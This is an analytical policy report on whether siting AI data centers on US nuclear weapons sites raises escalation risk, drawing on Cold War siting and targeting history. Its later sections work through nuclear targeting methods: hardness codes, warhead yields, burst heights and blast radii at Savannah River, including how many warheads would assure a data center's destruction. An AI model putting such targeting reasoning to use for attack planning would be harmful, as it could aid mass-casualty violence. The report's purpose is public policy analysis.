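# Do AI data centers on nuclear weapons sites add to the risk of escalation?

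## What is being built on Energy Department nuclear sites, and what is the dispute?

The US Department of Energy owns most of the land where the United States built its nuclear arsenal. Since 2025 it has been offering parts of the land to companies that want to build very large AI data centers. Three projects are moving ahead, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. Data centers this large might themselves become military targets, so it matters what is next to them.

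One view is that the choice of site changes little. A nuclear attacker would probably strike the important weapons sites anyway, so building a data center on one of them would not create a new target. It might even spare another town from becoming a target.

The opposing view concerns an earlier stage of conflict, before anyone has used a nuclear weapon. A rival afraid of losing the race for advanced AI would have a reason to attack the data centers with missiles, drones or sabotage. If the data centers are on a nuclear weapons site, US leaders could mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to disarm the United States and respond accordingly.

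These two views are compatible. The first is about what an attacker would do in a nuclear war and the second is about how a war might become nuclear, so a person could fully accept the first and still worry about the second. Hardly anyone has argued either one in print about these sites. Both are assembled from older work on nuclear targeting and escalation and newer work on rivalry over AI.

### The weapons complex

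The weapons complex is the set of US sites that design, make, assemble or maintain nuclear warheads and their materials. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside the Energy Department, runs the warhead program. The work has always been spread over many sites. Laboratories such as Los Alamos in New Mexico design warheads, other sites make the nuclear materials and parts, and workers at the Pantex plant in Texas assemble the weapons.

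Most of the sites now on offer to data center companies produced materials for that chain. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah and Portsmouth all enriched uranium, raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Savannah River's reactors made other ingredients, chiefly tritium and plutonium-239, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

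For escalation risk, a site's current use matters more than its Cold War history. Active sites still do nuclear weapons work, while former sites have stopped and the Energy Department is cleaning them up or finding other uses for them. Destroying an active site could reduce a country's ability to keep its arsenal working, unlike destroying a uranium plant that closed years ago.

The Savannah River Site is active. Its *Missions and Programs* describes tritium facilities, a plutonium processing plant under construction, and preparations for making pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's explosive power. Half of any stock decays in about twelve years, so a country has to keep refilling its warheads for as long as it keeps them.

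Oak Ridge also counts as active, because the Y-12 plant on the reservation makes uranium components for warheads. But that description fits some parts of the reservation better than others, and neither of the tracts the department offered to data center companies was at Y-12.

Paducah and Portsmouth are former sites. Idaho National Laboratory is harder to classify, but it belongs with them here because it makes nothing for warheads. It was mainly a center for testing reactors, though for decades it also recovered enriched uranium from spent fuel, and some of that uranium went back into the weapons program's reactors. It still handles spent fuel from the Navy's ships and submarines.

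### From sixteen sites to three projects

In April 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) proposed sixteen of its sites for AI infrastructure and asked companies how they might use the land, citing an executive order on sustaining American dominance in AI. On July 24 it chose four of them, Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, and said it was still evaluating others. In *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the effort "the next Manhattan Project". Other officials have since made the same comparison, which could encourage a foreign government to see these data centers as strategic assets.

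The department then invited bids site by site. Under similar terms at each site, a company leases the land, pays for the project, and builds, operates and eventually dismantles it. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) lists deadlines between early November and early December 2025 for the first three sites. The request for Paducah followed in November.

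A year later, two of the four listed sites have a developer. The department has turned away the bidders at Oak Ridge, at least for now, and there has been little recent news about the Idaho site. The largest project is at Portsmouth, which was not on the list. The table shows where the projects stood in late 2026. Data center companies measure a campus by the electricity it can draw, so a "1 GW data center" can draw one gigawatt, roughly the demand of 750,000 homes.

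| Site | Past weapons role | Present weapons role | Planned compute and power | Developer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Tritium and plutonium production | Active: tritium, plutonium processing plant under construction, preparation for pit production | 1 GW of compute; about 2 GW of generation on site, gas first and nuclear later | Amentum | Lease under negotiation |
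| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Uranium enrichment at K-25; warhead components at Y-12 | Active: uranium components at Y-12 | None at present | None | Department turned down proposals in 2026 but has not ruled out a later project |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Recovery of enriched uranium from spent fuel; mainly reactor research | No warhead work; handles naval spent fuel | No figure announced; about 44,000 acres on offer | None announced | Applications accepted on a rolling basis after November 2025 |
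| Paducah, Kentucky | Uranium enrichment | Former: plant closed in 2013, cleanup under way | 1.8 GW of compute; 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Brookfield (data centers), NextEra Energy (power) | Partners chosen July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Uranium enrichment | Former: cleanup under way | 10 GW of compute, split between federal and private land; more than 9 GW of gas generation | SB Energy, with OpenAI as main tenant | Layout and county agreement unsettled; first 800 MW expected in 2028 |

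The projects in the table total 12.8 GW of compute, of which 1 GW, about 8 percent, would be on a site that still does weapons work. So any concern that depends on active warhead production applies, for now, to one project.

That project began when NNSA (2025) offered ten tracts at Savannah River, totaling 3,103 acres, or less than two percent of the roughly 310-square-mile reservation. On July 20, 2026, NNSA (2026) picked Amentum, an engineering firm that has long worked for the department, to negotiate a lease in phases. NNSA said the selection "does not constitute a final lease award" and that the project still needs permits and safety and security reviews. It did not say which tract Amentum would use. It presented the project as a private development on leased land and did not mention any weapons work for the computers.

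Anyone trying to shut down a data center can target its electricity supply. The data centers planned at Savannah River would start on natural gas and move to nuclear generation, so a few years later that supply could include a reactor. As of December 2026 the project was still only planned. *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) described the site as a future home for data centers and counted eleven other data center projects in the same river basin, including Google's outside Augusta and OpenAI's near the coast, none of which needed a nuclear weapons site.

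In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had offered two parcels at Oak Ridge. One was a 95-acre tract west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the other was 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park, including ground where the K-25 plant once enriched uranium for atomic bombs. Companies submitted bids, but a spokesman told Pounds that the department was declining them for now to finish and sign leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason, so it would be a stretch to read the decision as a sign that officials worried about putting data centers near Y-12.

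Idaho was the first site to seek applicants, in September 2025. Officials said in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) that they would favor plans that paired data centers with new kinds of power, including advanced reactors. The land included the tract once intended for a small-reactor project that the company NuScale gave up in 2023, according to the Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 18 No. 34*. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have announced a developer. The reason could be weak bids, slow legal work or a shift of attention to Ohio and Kentucky.

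The Paducah project is larger than the one at Savannah River and further along. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and run the data centers, and the energy company NextEra will build and own the power plant. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement when the department announced the deal in July. The data centers will sit beside a cleanup that the department expects to finish in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion, according to ABC News.

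The largest project is at Portsmouth. The Trump administration announced it in February 2026 as part of a trade deal with Japan, and SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, held a groundbreaking on the federal site in March. In May, SB Energy applied for a state permit to build on about 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland to the north and east of the old plant. A company spokesperson told a reporter that this was not a second campus. The project's 10 GW would be split between the federal and private land, in proportions not yet settled, according to *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026).

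OpenAI agreed in August to lease about 8 GW of the proposed campus for twenty years. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, could not establish whether OpenAI's buildings would stand on the federal site, at least at first. This remains unclear. Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, found in October that new permit filings showed the campus expanding across the land around the plant. In draft terms dated November 18, Pike County officials (2026) described up to seventeen data center buildings "at and around" the campus and asked residents to comment before any definitive agreement with SB Energy.

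Co-location here means placing AI compute on the same federal reservation as present or past nuclear weapons work, so a data center on a farm across the road from Portsmouth is not co-located. But an attacker, or a president who has to decide quickly how to respond, might not notice the property line.

### What would count as added risk

Arguments about these sites tend to go wrong when people use one word for two things, especially "target". A state's *nuclear target set* is the places to which its war plans assign, or could assign, nuclear weapons. If a Russian plan assigned a warhead to the tritium facilities at Savannah River, those facilities would be in Russia's nuclear target set.

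An *aim point* is the exact spot at which a warhead is aimed. A planner could put one aim point on the tritium buildings at Savannah River and none on a data center several miles away on the same site. The claim that a nuclear attacker would strike these sites anyway is about target sets, so it does not establish that the data center would be destroyed. That depends on the aim points and on how far the damage reaches.

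A conflict crosses the *nuclear threshold* when a nuclear weapon is first detonated in it. A conventional missile that wrecks a substation at Paducah would not cross it. *Escalation risk* is the chance that a conflict becomes more violent, and what matters most here is the chance that it crosses the nuclear threshold. If a cyberattack on a data center's power supply led to air strikes in reply, and those strikes led to a nuclear threat, the conflict would have escalated twice without crossing the threshold.

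*Entanglement* means links between nuclear and non-nuclear assets that let an attack on one threaten, or seem to threaten, the other. Officials could mistake a missile meant for a data center at Savannah River for an attack on the tritium supply. They would have to decide how to respond by guessing the attacker's intentions from minutes or hours of evidence.

In this report, a data center on a nuclear weapons site "adds to the risk" if it raises the risk of escalation more than the same compute would elsewhere. A gigawatt of AI chips may attract an attack wherever it is built, so any danger from the chips themselves is not an argument against Savannah River in particular.

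A little arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the chance that a rival attacks the compute without nuclear weapons, and *q* the chance that such an attack then leads to nuclear use. The risk by this route is *p* × *q*, and what co-location adds is the difference between two such products:

(*p* × *q* at the weapons site) − (*p* × *q* elsewhere)

The two factors can move in opposite directions. A rival might hesitate to bomb a nuclear weapons site, which would lower *p*, but the danger of a misreading would raise *q*. In an invented example, the chance of an attack is 2 percent at an ordinary location and 1 percent at a weapons site, and the chance of nuclear use after an attack is 5 percent at the ordinary location and 20 percent at the weapons site. The overall risk of nuclear use is then 0.1 percent at the ordinary location and 0.2 percent at the weapons site. If *q* at the weapons site were 8 percent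 instead, the risk there would be 0.08 percent, and co-location would make nuclear use slightly less likely.

Nobody has measured either number. The comparison also varies by site, because leaders in Washington have much less reason to see a strike on a closed plant as an attack on their arsenal than a strike on a working one. At Portsmouth, the alternative to building on the site may be building on adjacent land.

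## Which of these sites were Cold War targets, and how do we know?

The claim that a nuclear attacker would hit these sites anyway is a claim about Soviet and later Russian war plans. Moscow does not appear to have released any list of its nuclear targets in the United States, so anyone who states as fact that Savannah River or Oak Ridge was on such a list is inferring it.

An inference that a site was a target can still be well supported. US officials spent decades guessing what the Soviet Union would attack, and some of their guesses are public. They also considered the threat of Soviet bombers when choosing locations for several of these plants. The US Air Force's plans for attacking the Soviet atomic industry are weaker evidence, because using them requires assuming that the Soviet Union thought about such targets the same way the United States did.

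### The missing list

The closest thing to a Soviet list of American targets is a study that the US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, finished in June 1956. It covered the weapons SAC would need in 1959 to attack the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, published the study in December 2015 and at the time knew of no comparable declassified document from any period of the Cold War. A Soviet counterpart could have come out since, but there is no obvious sign of one.

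Even a complete Soviet target list might not fully show which of these sites were targets. SAC's list identified targets by code numbers, and the key, a reference work called the "Bombing Encyclopedia", was still secret when the list came out, according to the New York Times' *1950s U.S. Nuclear Target List Offers Chilling Insight* (2015). Historians could count the atomic research centers that SAC had listed in Moscow, but they could not always tell which buildings it meant. Planners also changed their priorities as new intelligence came in, so a Soviet list from 1956 would be poor evidence of the targets in 1985 and even poorer evidence of the targets today.

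### Out of reach of the bombers

The best-documented American guesses about Soviet targeting are the ones that shaped where the plants were built. *History of the Production Complex* (1987) covers most of those siting decisions. History Associates, a firm of historians, wrote it for the Energy Department from the records of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the weapons program in 1947.

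During the Second World War, the War Department feared attacks by carrier-based aircraft, so it wanted new munitions plants between the Appalachians and the Rockies and at least 200 miles from the Canadian and Mexican borders. The search for sites led to Oak Ridge in 1942. Planners intended to put every part of the bomb project on that one reservation, mainly for secrecy, but they moved the plutonium work to Hanford, in Washington State, because they feared a reactor accident.

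After the war, concentrating so much in so few places began to look like a mistake. In the fall of 1947, an Army study questioned whether the military could defend Hanford, because the Pacific Northwest was now, in theory, within range of Soviet bombers. The commission considered building a second Hanford somewhere safer, estimated the cost at $270 million, and shelved the idea. It reconsidered in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when the estimate had risen to $430 million, and again decided against it. Its staff argued that Los Alamos had enough plutonium in stock to keep making weapons for a while, and that more enriched uranium could make up for the loss of Hanford's production. Officials took the possibility of an attack on Hanford seriously enough to consider building a second site twice.

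As the range of Soviet aircraft grew, the Northwest was ruled out first, then the rest of the West and the northern states. By 1950 the commission's staff were limiting their surveys to the South and the Ohio River region.

Savannah River was the first big project under the new rules. The commission wanted reactors to make tritium for the hydrogen bomb, and it asked the military where they would be safe. The Defense Department supplied a map whose preferred area, the "First Defense Zone", covered most of the old Confederacy, Kentucky and the southern edges of a few neighboring states, but excluded Florida and a 100-mile strip along the coasts. Beyond it were two more zones that bombers from Siberia could now reach. The department also asked the commission to stay out of the industrial Northeast, where a new plant would have created an even more attractive target. This was an early version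 of the worry about co-location, that putting valuable things together makes the whole place more valuable to an attacker.

But the map only narrowed the search. DuPont, the chemical company that was to build the plant, considered 105 sites and cut them to five, based mostly on water, terrain and the size of nearby towns. The chosen site was outside the First Defense Zone because it was less than 100 miles from the ocean, and the Defense Department did not object. At one point DuPont also got permission to search the second zone for colder river water.

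DuPont's engineers considered the possibility of an attack on the site. They wanted to space the reactors two miles apart for safety, and suggested that two and a half miles would give more protection if a missile hit a neighboring reactor. Partly because of the wider spacing, the planned reservation grew from 160,000 to 240,000 acres, and the government relocated the town of Ellenton. Savannah River has spare land to lease today partly because planners in 1950 allowed for reactor accidents and, to a lesser extent, missiles.

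The Paducah plant exists because the government decided to disperse uranium enrichment. Until 1950 all of the country's gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through fine barriers, were at Oak Ridge. The Atomic Energy Commission's production director, Walter Williams, concluded in 1949 that Oak Ridge was not unduly vulnerable, and the commission kept building there. The Korean War prompted a reassessment, and in September 1950 a joint group from the commission and the Defense Department recommended putting most of the new capacity elsewhere. The search covered government land inside the "strategically safe" zone and at least 150 miles from Oak Ridge, and it ended with the choice of an old Army explosives works near Paducah. A rival site in Louisiana was judged less suitable partly because its water supply lay off the site, where an attacker could reach it.

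One commissioner, Thomas Murray, objected to the plan for powering Paducah. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which already supplied Oak Ridge, had offered to supply power to the new plant too, and Murray thought a second plant without its own source of power defeated the purpose of building it. The commission later signed up a group of private utilities to build a separate power station nearby, while still negotiating with the authority for another.

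Portsmouth followed in 1952. Every candidate site had to be at least 150 miles from both Oak Ridge and Paducah, and the contractor rated Louisville and Cincinnati as secure as Portsmouth. Fear of bombers led the commission to the Ohio Valley, but it settled on Pike County, its third choice, because business and civic groups in Louisville did not want an atomic plant and building unions in Cincinnati insisted on double pay for the second shift.

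The threat of Soviet bombers had little influence on the choice of Idaho, which the commission picked in 1949 as a place to test experimental reactors. The commission preferred it to a site in Montana mainly for its soil, drainage and climate. Montana's nearness to the Canadian border was only one of the points against it. Idaho is also in the West, a region the commission soon ruled out for its production plants.

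This is good evidence that US officials expected the Soviet Union to attack the plants, but much weaker evidence that it intended to or could have. The National Security Archive notes that even the M-4, a jet bomber that alarmed Washington when it flew over Red Square in 1954, could not reach the United States and return. Only its successor and the Tu-95 gave the Soviet air force a real intercontinental capability. The commission drew its safe zones to prepare for a threat that was still mostly in the future.

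The protection did not last long once that threat arrived. It depended on distance, which varied with where the attack came from. A bomber from Anadyr, in the far northeast of Siberia, would have flown about 2,600 miles to reach Hanford and about 4,500 to reach Savannah River. For a bomber near the limit of its range, the extra 1,900 miles could make the mission impossible. A missile from Plesetsk, an early Soviet missile base in northern Russia, would have traveled about 4,800 miles to Hanford and about 5,100 to Savannah River. A missile that could reach Hanford could be built to reach Savannah River too, and fighter defenses along the way could not stop it. By the 1970s, federal civil defense planners planned for 15 to 30 minutes of warning for the whole country.

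Dispersal remained slightly more effective protection than distance, because an attacker still needed a separate weapon for each distant plant. But that only helps against an attacker who is short of weapons.

### What civil defense planners expected

Once Soviet weapons could reach anywhere in the country, federal officials had to decide which places to evacuate. Their planning maps are the closest public equivalent to an official US estimate of Soviet targets, but the officials were trying to save lives, so they had reason to include any place that might plausibly be hit.

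The standard reference was the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency's *High risk areas* (1975), a 107-page set of maps that planners usually called TR-82. The maps assumed a large-scale attack. In October 1978 Congress asked the agency, then part of the Pentagon, to look more closely at places with missile fields, bomber bases or important defense laboratories. The resulting study was Sullivan, Hulburt and colleagues' *Civil Defense Needs of High-Risk Areas of the United States* (1979).

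They compared two attacks. The first was on US nuclear forces alone: nine missile fields, 36 bomber bases and two submarine bases. The second added about 80 defense-related research facilities, each hit by a one-megaton weapon exploding in the air. The first attack put about 7 million people at risk from blast and heat. The second put about 75 million at risk, because many of the facilities were in big cities.

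In New Mexico, Sullivan and colleagues assumed attacks on Los Alamos, the White Sands Missile Range, and Albuquerque, including the research facilities at Kirtland Air Force Base. Los Alamos and Sandia, the laboratory at Kirtland, were part of the weapons complex and still are. On its face, this federal study treats weapons laboratories as nuclear targets.

This evidence is limited in three ways. Congress had already described such places as "prime targets" when it ordered the study, so the study started from that conclusion. Sullivan and colleagues thought an attack of this kind relatively unlikely, and used it to represent something between a strike on nuclear forces and an all-out attack. Their 80 places were also research facilities, and the case for hitting a design laboratory does not automatically apply to a uranium plant or a tritium reactor.

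TR-82 had left out many of the laboratories, and New Mexico's evacuation plan treated Los Alamos as a refuge. If war threatened, about 21,300 people from Albuquerque were supposed to go and stay there, more than doubling the town's population of about 18,000. So in 1979 one set of federally funded plans would have sent evacuees to Los Alamos, while another assumed a one-megaton explosion over it. Sullivan and colleagues noted in a footnote that nobody could know in advance how an attack would be arranged. Since US officials could not agree about Los Alamos, confident claims about what Soviet planners intended for Paducah deserve some suspicion.

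There was far more agreement about the missile fields. The agency gave them priority in its evacuation planning. In a later study for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the System Planning Corporation, the contractor which produced the 1979 report, looked at 15 Missouri counties around the missile silos of Whiteman Air Force Base. Missiles that could be fired within minutes were an attacker's obvious first target, more urgent than a plant that made parts for next year's warheads.

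The last big Cold War estimate was FEMA's *Nuclear Attack Planning Base* (1987), which projected the effects of a Soviet attack as of 1990. It was originally marked as not for public release, but the government made it public in 2005. FEMA estimated blast, fire and radiation by county, so the figures are only a rough guide to whether it expected an attack on a particular plant. In rural Pike County, Ohio, a forecast of heavy blast would point fairly clearly to the uranium plant, because there was little else to attack. In Anderson County, Tennessee, which contains part of the Oak Ridge reservation, an attack on the warhead plant could produce much the same figure as an attack on the national laboratory. Like the other estimates, this one is weak evidence of Soviet targeting because it records only what Americans expected.

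### What the Air Force planned for Soviet plants

The 1956 SAC study has the advantage of being an actual military planning document. SAC planned to first destroy what it called Soviet "Air Power". If the fighting went on, it would turn to the "systematic destruction" of more than 1,200 cities in the Soviet bloc, including their factories, power grids and railroad yards.

SAC listed more than 1,100 airfields as "Air Power" targets, but it also included government control centers, fuel stocks, nuclear weapons storage sites and the atomic industry in that category. It therefore placed the Soviet counterparts of Oak Ridge and Savannah River in its top-priority group, ahead of ordinary industry. SAC planned to attack that group with hydrogen bombs of 1.7 to 9 megatons, detonated at ground level. It wanted a 90 percent chance of destroying each target.

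This is the best support for the view that weapons plants were natural nuclear targets. If Soviet planners reasoned as SAC did, they would have put Savannah River high on their target list because, like the bomber bases on that list, it was part of the means of delivering a nuclear attack.

Inferring Moscow's targets from SAC's has problems, though. SAC's priority numbers rank airfields against airfields and cities against cities, so they do not show how a uranium plant compared with a bomber base. The atomic targets that the National Security Archive could identify in the two largest Soviet cities were research centers, five around Moscow and two in Leningrad, rather than remote production plants. SAC may also have grouped neighboring installations into "target islands" and aimed at the middle, so a listed installation did not necessarily get its own bomb.

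A bigger difficulty with the comparison is that SAC expected to have plenty of weapons. The US stockpile grew from about 2,400 weapons in 1955 to more than 12,000 in 1959. SAC listed 3,400 aim points when it assumed an ample supply of bomb material, and 1,209 when it assumed a limited supply. Soviet planners in the 1950s had far fewer ways of reaching the United States, so they would have had to be more selective. They could easily have used what they had on bomber bases and a few large cities and left the uranium plants alone. The comparison works better for the 1970s and 1980s, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads on long-range missiles, enough to hit lower-priority targets as well.

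Destroying a plant may achieve little in a short war, since tritium not yet in a warhead cannot affect a war that is over in a week. SAC thought the opening phase might well decide the war, but it still listed the atomic industry as a target, perhaps to hedge against a longer war or to stop the Soviet Union from rearming afterward. Soviet planners may have had the same aims, but the public record does not show whether they did.

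### The active sites

The evidence is strongest for Savannah River, which was very probably a Soviet nuclear target by the 1970s and quite possibly well before. From the 1950s it was one of two places where the United States made plutonium on a large scale, and it was the main source of tritium. The site produced 36.1 metric tons of weapon-grade plutonium, according to Brookings' *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Production and Naval Nuclear Propulsion Complex*. The commission expected the Soviet Union to attack such plants, and the site's builder allowed for missile hits in the layout. SAC ranked the equivalent Soviet plants in its first group.

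Savannah River is probably in Russia's target plans today. Its big production reactors are shut, but it is the only place in the Brookings survey, last revised in 2002, that refills warheads with tritium. During the Cold War the Atomic Energy Commission deliberately duplicated its plants, and in the 1960s it kept reactors running at both Hanford and Savannah River partly so that each site could return to full production in an emergency. Today's smaller complex has fewer spare plants, which may make the tritium buildings a more tempting target than any single reactor was in 1960. The future pit plant would add another target. But Russia has fewer warheads than the Soviet Union had, and a planner expecting a short war could still target Savannah River last.

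An attacker would want to hit the production facilities, which cover about 16 of the site's 310 square miles, according to Brookings.

The case for Oak Ridge is almost as strong. It was the country's only site for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion until the early 1950s, and it made warhead parts throughout the Cold War. It too was very probably a Soviet target by the 1970s. The case for its being a target today rests almost entirely on Y-12, which held 189 metric tons of uranium-235 in 1996, the largest figure Brookings gives for any operating site. Y-12 covers 811 of the reservation's more than 35,000 acres. The original reason to target the old K-25 grounds, where the department offered land for a data center, is gone.

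The Cold War record is about the Soviet Union, so it is little help in understanding China. We can only guess what Chinese planners think of tritium plants in South Carolina.

### The former sites, and Idaho

Paducah and Portsmouth were probably Soviet targets at some point, and the case is strongest for the years when the United States was racing to enlarge its stockpile. Both plants were huge, fixed and impossible to hide. When the commission chose Portsmouth, it contracted for 1.8 gigawatts of electricity to run the plant, as much as the data centers now planned at Paducah would use. The case starts to weaken in 1953, when the commission realized it had overbuilt. In 1962 President Kennedy told it to cut production to match the number of weapons the military expected to need. After that, losing one enrichment plant would have hurt the arsenal less. A Soviet planner with warheads to spare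 might still have kept both plants on the list, if only as heavy industry.

These sites now have little value as weapons targets, because destroying what is left would not deprive the United States of any weapons. At Paducah, for example, a strike would destroy an old plant that the Energy Department has to demolish anyway. Old entries can stay on target lists out of habit, so Russia could still be targeting these sites. But anyone who argues that Russia would strike Paducah needs a reason that still applies now that the plant has closed.

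Idaho was a doubtful target even during the Cold War. From 1968 some of the uranium it recovered fed the Savannah River reactors, so an attack on Idaho could eventually have slowed weapons production, but only indirectly. Its work for the nuclear navy was a stronger reason to target it, and may still be. Today there is almost no case for targeting it as a warhead site.

The argument that these sites would be attacked even without data centers is most convincing at Savannah River, which is due to get only a small share of the planned compute. The rest is planned in and around Paducah and Portsmouth, where the Cold War reason for an attack has mostly gone. If those places are on anyone's list of nuclear targets ten years from now, the data centers and their power plants may well be the reason.

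## Would an AI data center change a nuclear attack plan?

The argument that a data center on a weapons site changes little has four premises:

1. A nuclear-armed rival already has the site in its nuclear target set.
2. The rival would strike the site in any large nuclear attack.
3. The same strike would destroy the data center, so the rival would not need to add a warhead for it.
4. The data center would not give the rival a new occasion for a nuclear strike.

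If all four premises hold, the rival's plans change little. The Cold War record supports the premise about target sets fairly well for Russia and the active sites, but poorly for Paducah and Portsmouth. Whether the other three hold depends on the size of the attack, the distances on the ground and what the computers are used for.

The premise about occasions matters most for escalation risk, because a new reason to fire a single warhead could make a nuclear war more likely. Adding one warhead to an attack that already has a thousand would make a nuclear war slightly worse, but no more likely.

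### Large attacks and smaller ones

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, is still a useful guide to what Americans thought a Soviet attack would involve. Its appendix, reproduced by Atomic Archive, summarizes attacks that the Pentagon and other agencies had modeled. The narrowest hit only missile silos. Wider ones added bomber bases and submarine facilities, then other military installations, then economic targets. The most extreme also targeted the population.

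Weapons plants do not appear by name in any of these groups. They fit best among the other military installations. If they were counted there, an attack confined to silos, bombers and submarines would have missed Savannah River. Even in the wider attacks, the analysts assumed damage to only 77 to 90 percent of those installations. It is reasonable to expect an all-out Russian attack to include Savannah River, but much less reasonable to expect every attack with more than a few warheads to do so.

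Other analysts have classed the weapons plants as part of a country's nuclear forces, as the US Air Force did in its 1956 target list. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that also studies nuclear weapons, did the same in its 2001 computer model of a US attack on Russia.

### From a target to an aim point

NRDC's *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces* (2001) is unusually helpful because it describes the steps between naming a target and assigning it a warhead. NRDC worked from public sources, including satellite images and a 1989 NATO targeting handbook, so the attack it describes is an approximation of the real US plan.

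A planner starts with how much blast the target can withstand. The NATO handbook gave each kind of structure a code, and the code for severe damage to a plant that makes nuclear weapon components was 19Q7. The 19 is a measure of hardness, or resistance to blast. The Q means that the blast wave would do its damage mainly by the force of its wind rather than by crushing the structure, which would be marked P. The 7 corrects for the longer-lasting blast of larger explosions.

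The next step is to choose a warhead and a height for the explosion. NRDC chose the W76, a 100-kiloton warhead carried by US submarines, and calculated that the best height against these plants was 400 meters. At that height the warhead would severely damage a plant within 1.05 kilometers and moderately damage one within 1.23 kilometers. NRDC then drew circles with those radii on satellite images, centered on the target buildings, and treated each center as an aim point.

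The model assigned 29 warheads to the eleven cities of Russia's weapons design and production complex. It assigned five to Seversk, which had plutonium reactors and several other plants, and one to Zarechny, a warhead assembly city.

Estimated casualties depend heavily on where the warheads are aimed. Two warheads on Sarov were estimated to cause 73,000 casualties in a city of 83,000. Two on Zheleznogorsk were estimated to cause only 1,000 in a city of 100,000, presumably because most people lived well away from the aim points. A data center on a large weapons site could also be far enough from the aim points to escape damage.

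NRDC estimated that blast would cause about 351,000 casualties across all eleven cities, including 147,000 deaths. When it assumed that the explosions would start mass fires, its estimate of deaths rose to about 370,000.

The full attack used only about 2 percent of its 1,289 warheads on the weapons complex. It used 720, or 56 percent, on missile silos, because the hardest silos can withstand thousands of pounds of pressure per square inch and NRDC assigned two warheads to each silo. Factories and laboratories are easier to destroy. A country with a large arsenal therefore has enough warheads to target an entire weapons complex and add one for a data center.

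### A worked example at Savannah River

The tract at Savannah River has not been announced, so this example assumes that the data center is five miles from the tritium buildings. If the 310-square-mile site were a circle, its radius would be about ten miles, so five miles would be a middling distance from a building near the center. The site has plenty of room for a data center. The Department of Energy's *Savannah River Site Land Use Plan* (2013) counted 14,076 acres in use for the site's missions, about 7 percent of the total. Nearly all the rest was under natural resource management.

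The actual distance could be shorter. Developers want roads, water and power lines, which tend to be near existing buildings. A department evaluation, summarized with the files for NNSA's *Request for Proposals*, gave Savannah River a high score partly because it was close to existing nuclear facilities.

OTA measured blast in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure. It gave these distances for a one-megaton explosion 8,000 feet up:

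- 5 psi at 4.4 miles, enough to destroy lightly built commercial buildings
- 3 psi at 5.9 miles, enough to blow away the walls of typical steel-frame buildings
- 1 psi at 11.6 miles, enough to damage structures and send glass flying

For other warheads, the distances change with the cube root of the explosive yield, a rule that appears in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a US government handbook:

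distance = distance for one megaton × (yield in megatons)^(1/3)

The multiplier is about 0.46 for 100 kilotons and 0.93 for 800 kilotons, so the effects of a warhead eight times as powerful reach only twice as far. Most of the warheads on Russia's long-range missiles have yields in this range, according to outside estimates. The height of an air burst scales the same way, to about 3,700 feet for the smaller warhead and 7,400 feet for the larger one. The table also includes ground-level explosions, scaled from OTA's separate figures for a one-megaton surface burst.

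| Explosion at the tritium buildings | 5 psi reaches | 1 psi reaches | Effect of blast on a data center five miles away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons, in the air | 2.0 miles | 5.4 miles | Light damage |
| 800 kilotons, in the air | 4.1 miles | 10.8 miles | Walls blown away, severe damage |
| 100 kilotons, on the ground | 1.3 miles | 3.4 miles | Little or none |
| 800 kilotons, on the ground | 2.5 miles | 6.9 miles | Light damage |

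Only the large air burst would wreck the data center. The others might break cooling equipment outside the building, but most of the chips would probably survive. NRDC's own figure for 100 kilotons is a rough check on the scaling. For an explosion at 400 meters, 5 psi reaches 2.4 kilometers (1.5 miles), between the table's results for a higher burst and a burst on the ground.

A steel-frame data center would keep its walls if it were more than 2.7 miles from a 100-kiloton air burst, or 5.5 miles from an 800-kiloton one. Circles with those radii cover about 24 and 94 square miles. So a single 800-kiloton warhead aimed at the tritium buildings would leave at least 70 percent of the site outside the larger circle, wherever on the site those buildings are.

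More aim points would leave less of the site outside the area of damage. NNSA's *Update on the Savannah River Site Management and Operating Contract* (2026) gives fiscal year 2035 as the goal for delivering the site's plutonium processing plant. A warhead aimed at that plant could land much closer to the data center or farther away. The damage also depends on the height of the explosion. A planner who thought important rooms were underground might choose a surface burst, which does more damage nearby and less at a distance than an air burst.

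An attacker that wanted to be sure of destroying the data center would therefore probably give it its own aim point, unless the tract is close to the weapons work. The department expected to lease about 250 to 450 acres, according to Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power*. If the data center is about as sturdy as the weapons plants in NRDC's model, a 100-kiloton warhead would severely damage everything within a circle of about 860 acres, so one accurate warhead could cover the whole lease. A cautious planner might add a second in case the first failed.

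### Power loss, fire and fallout

A data center may stop working even if the building is still standing, because its electrical equipment is especially fragile. In NRDC's description of a weapons plant, a blast that only moderately damages the main building still wrecks switches and circuit breakers and knocks down the frames of the switchyard, where power lines connect to the plant.

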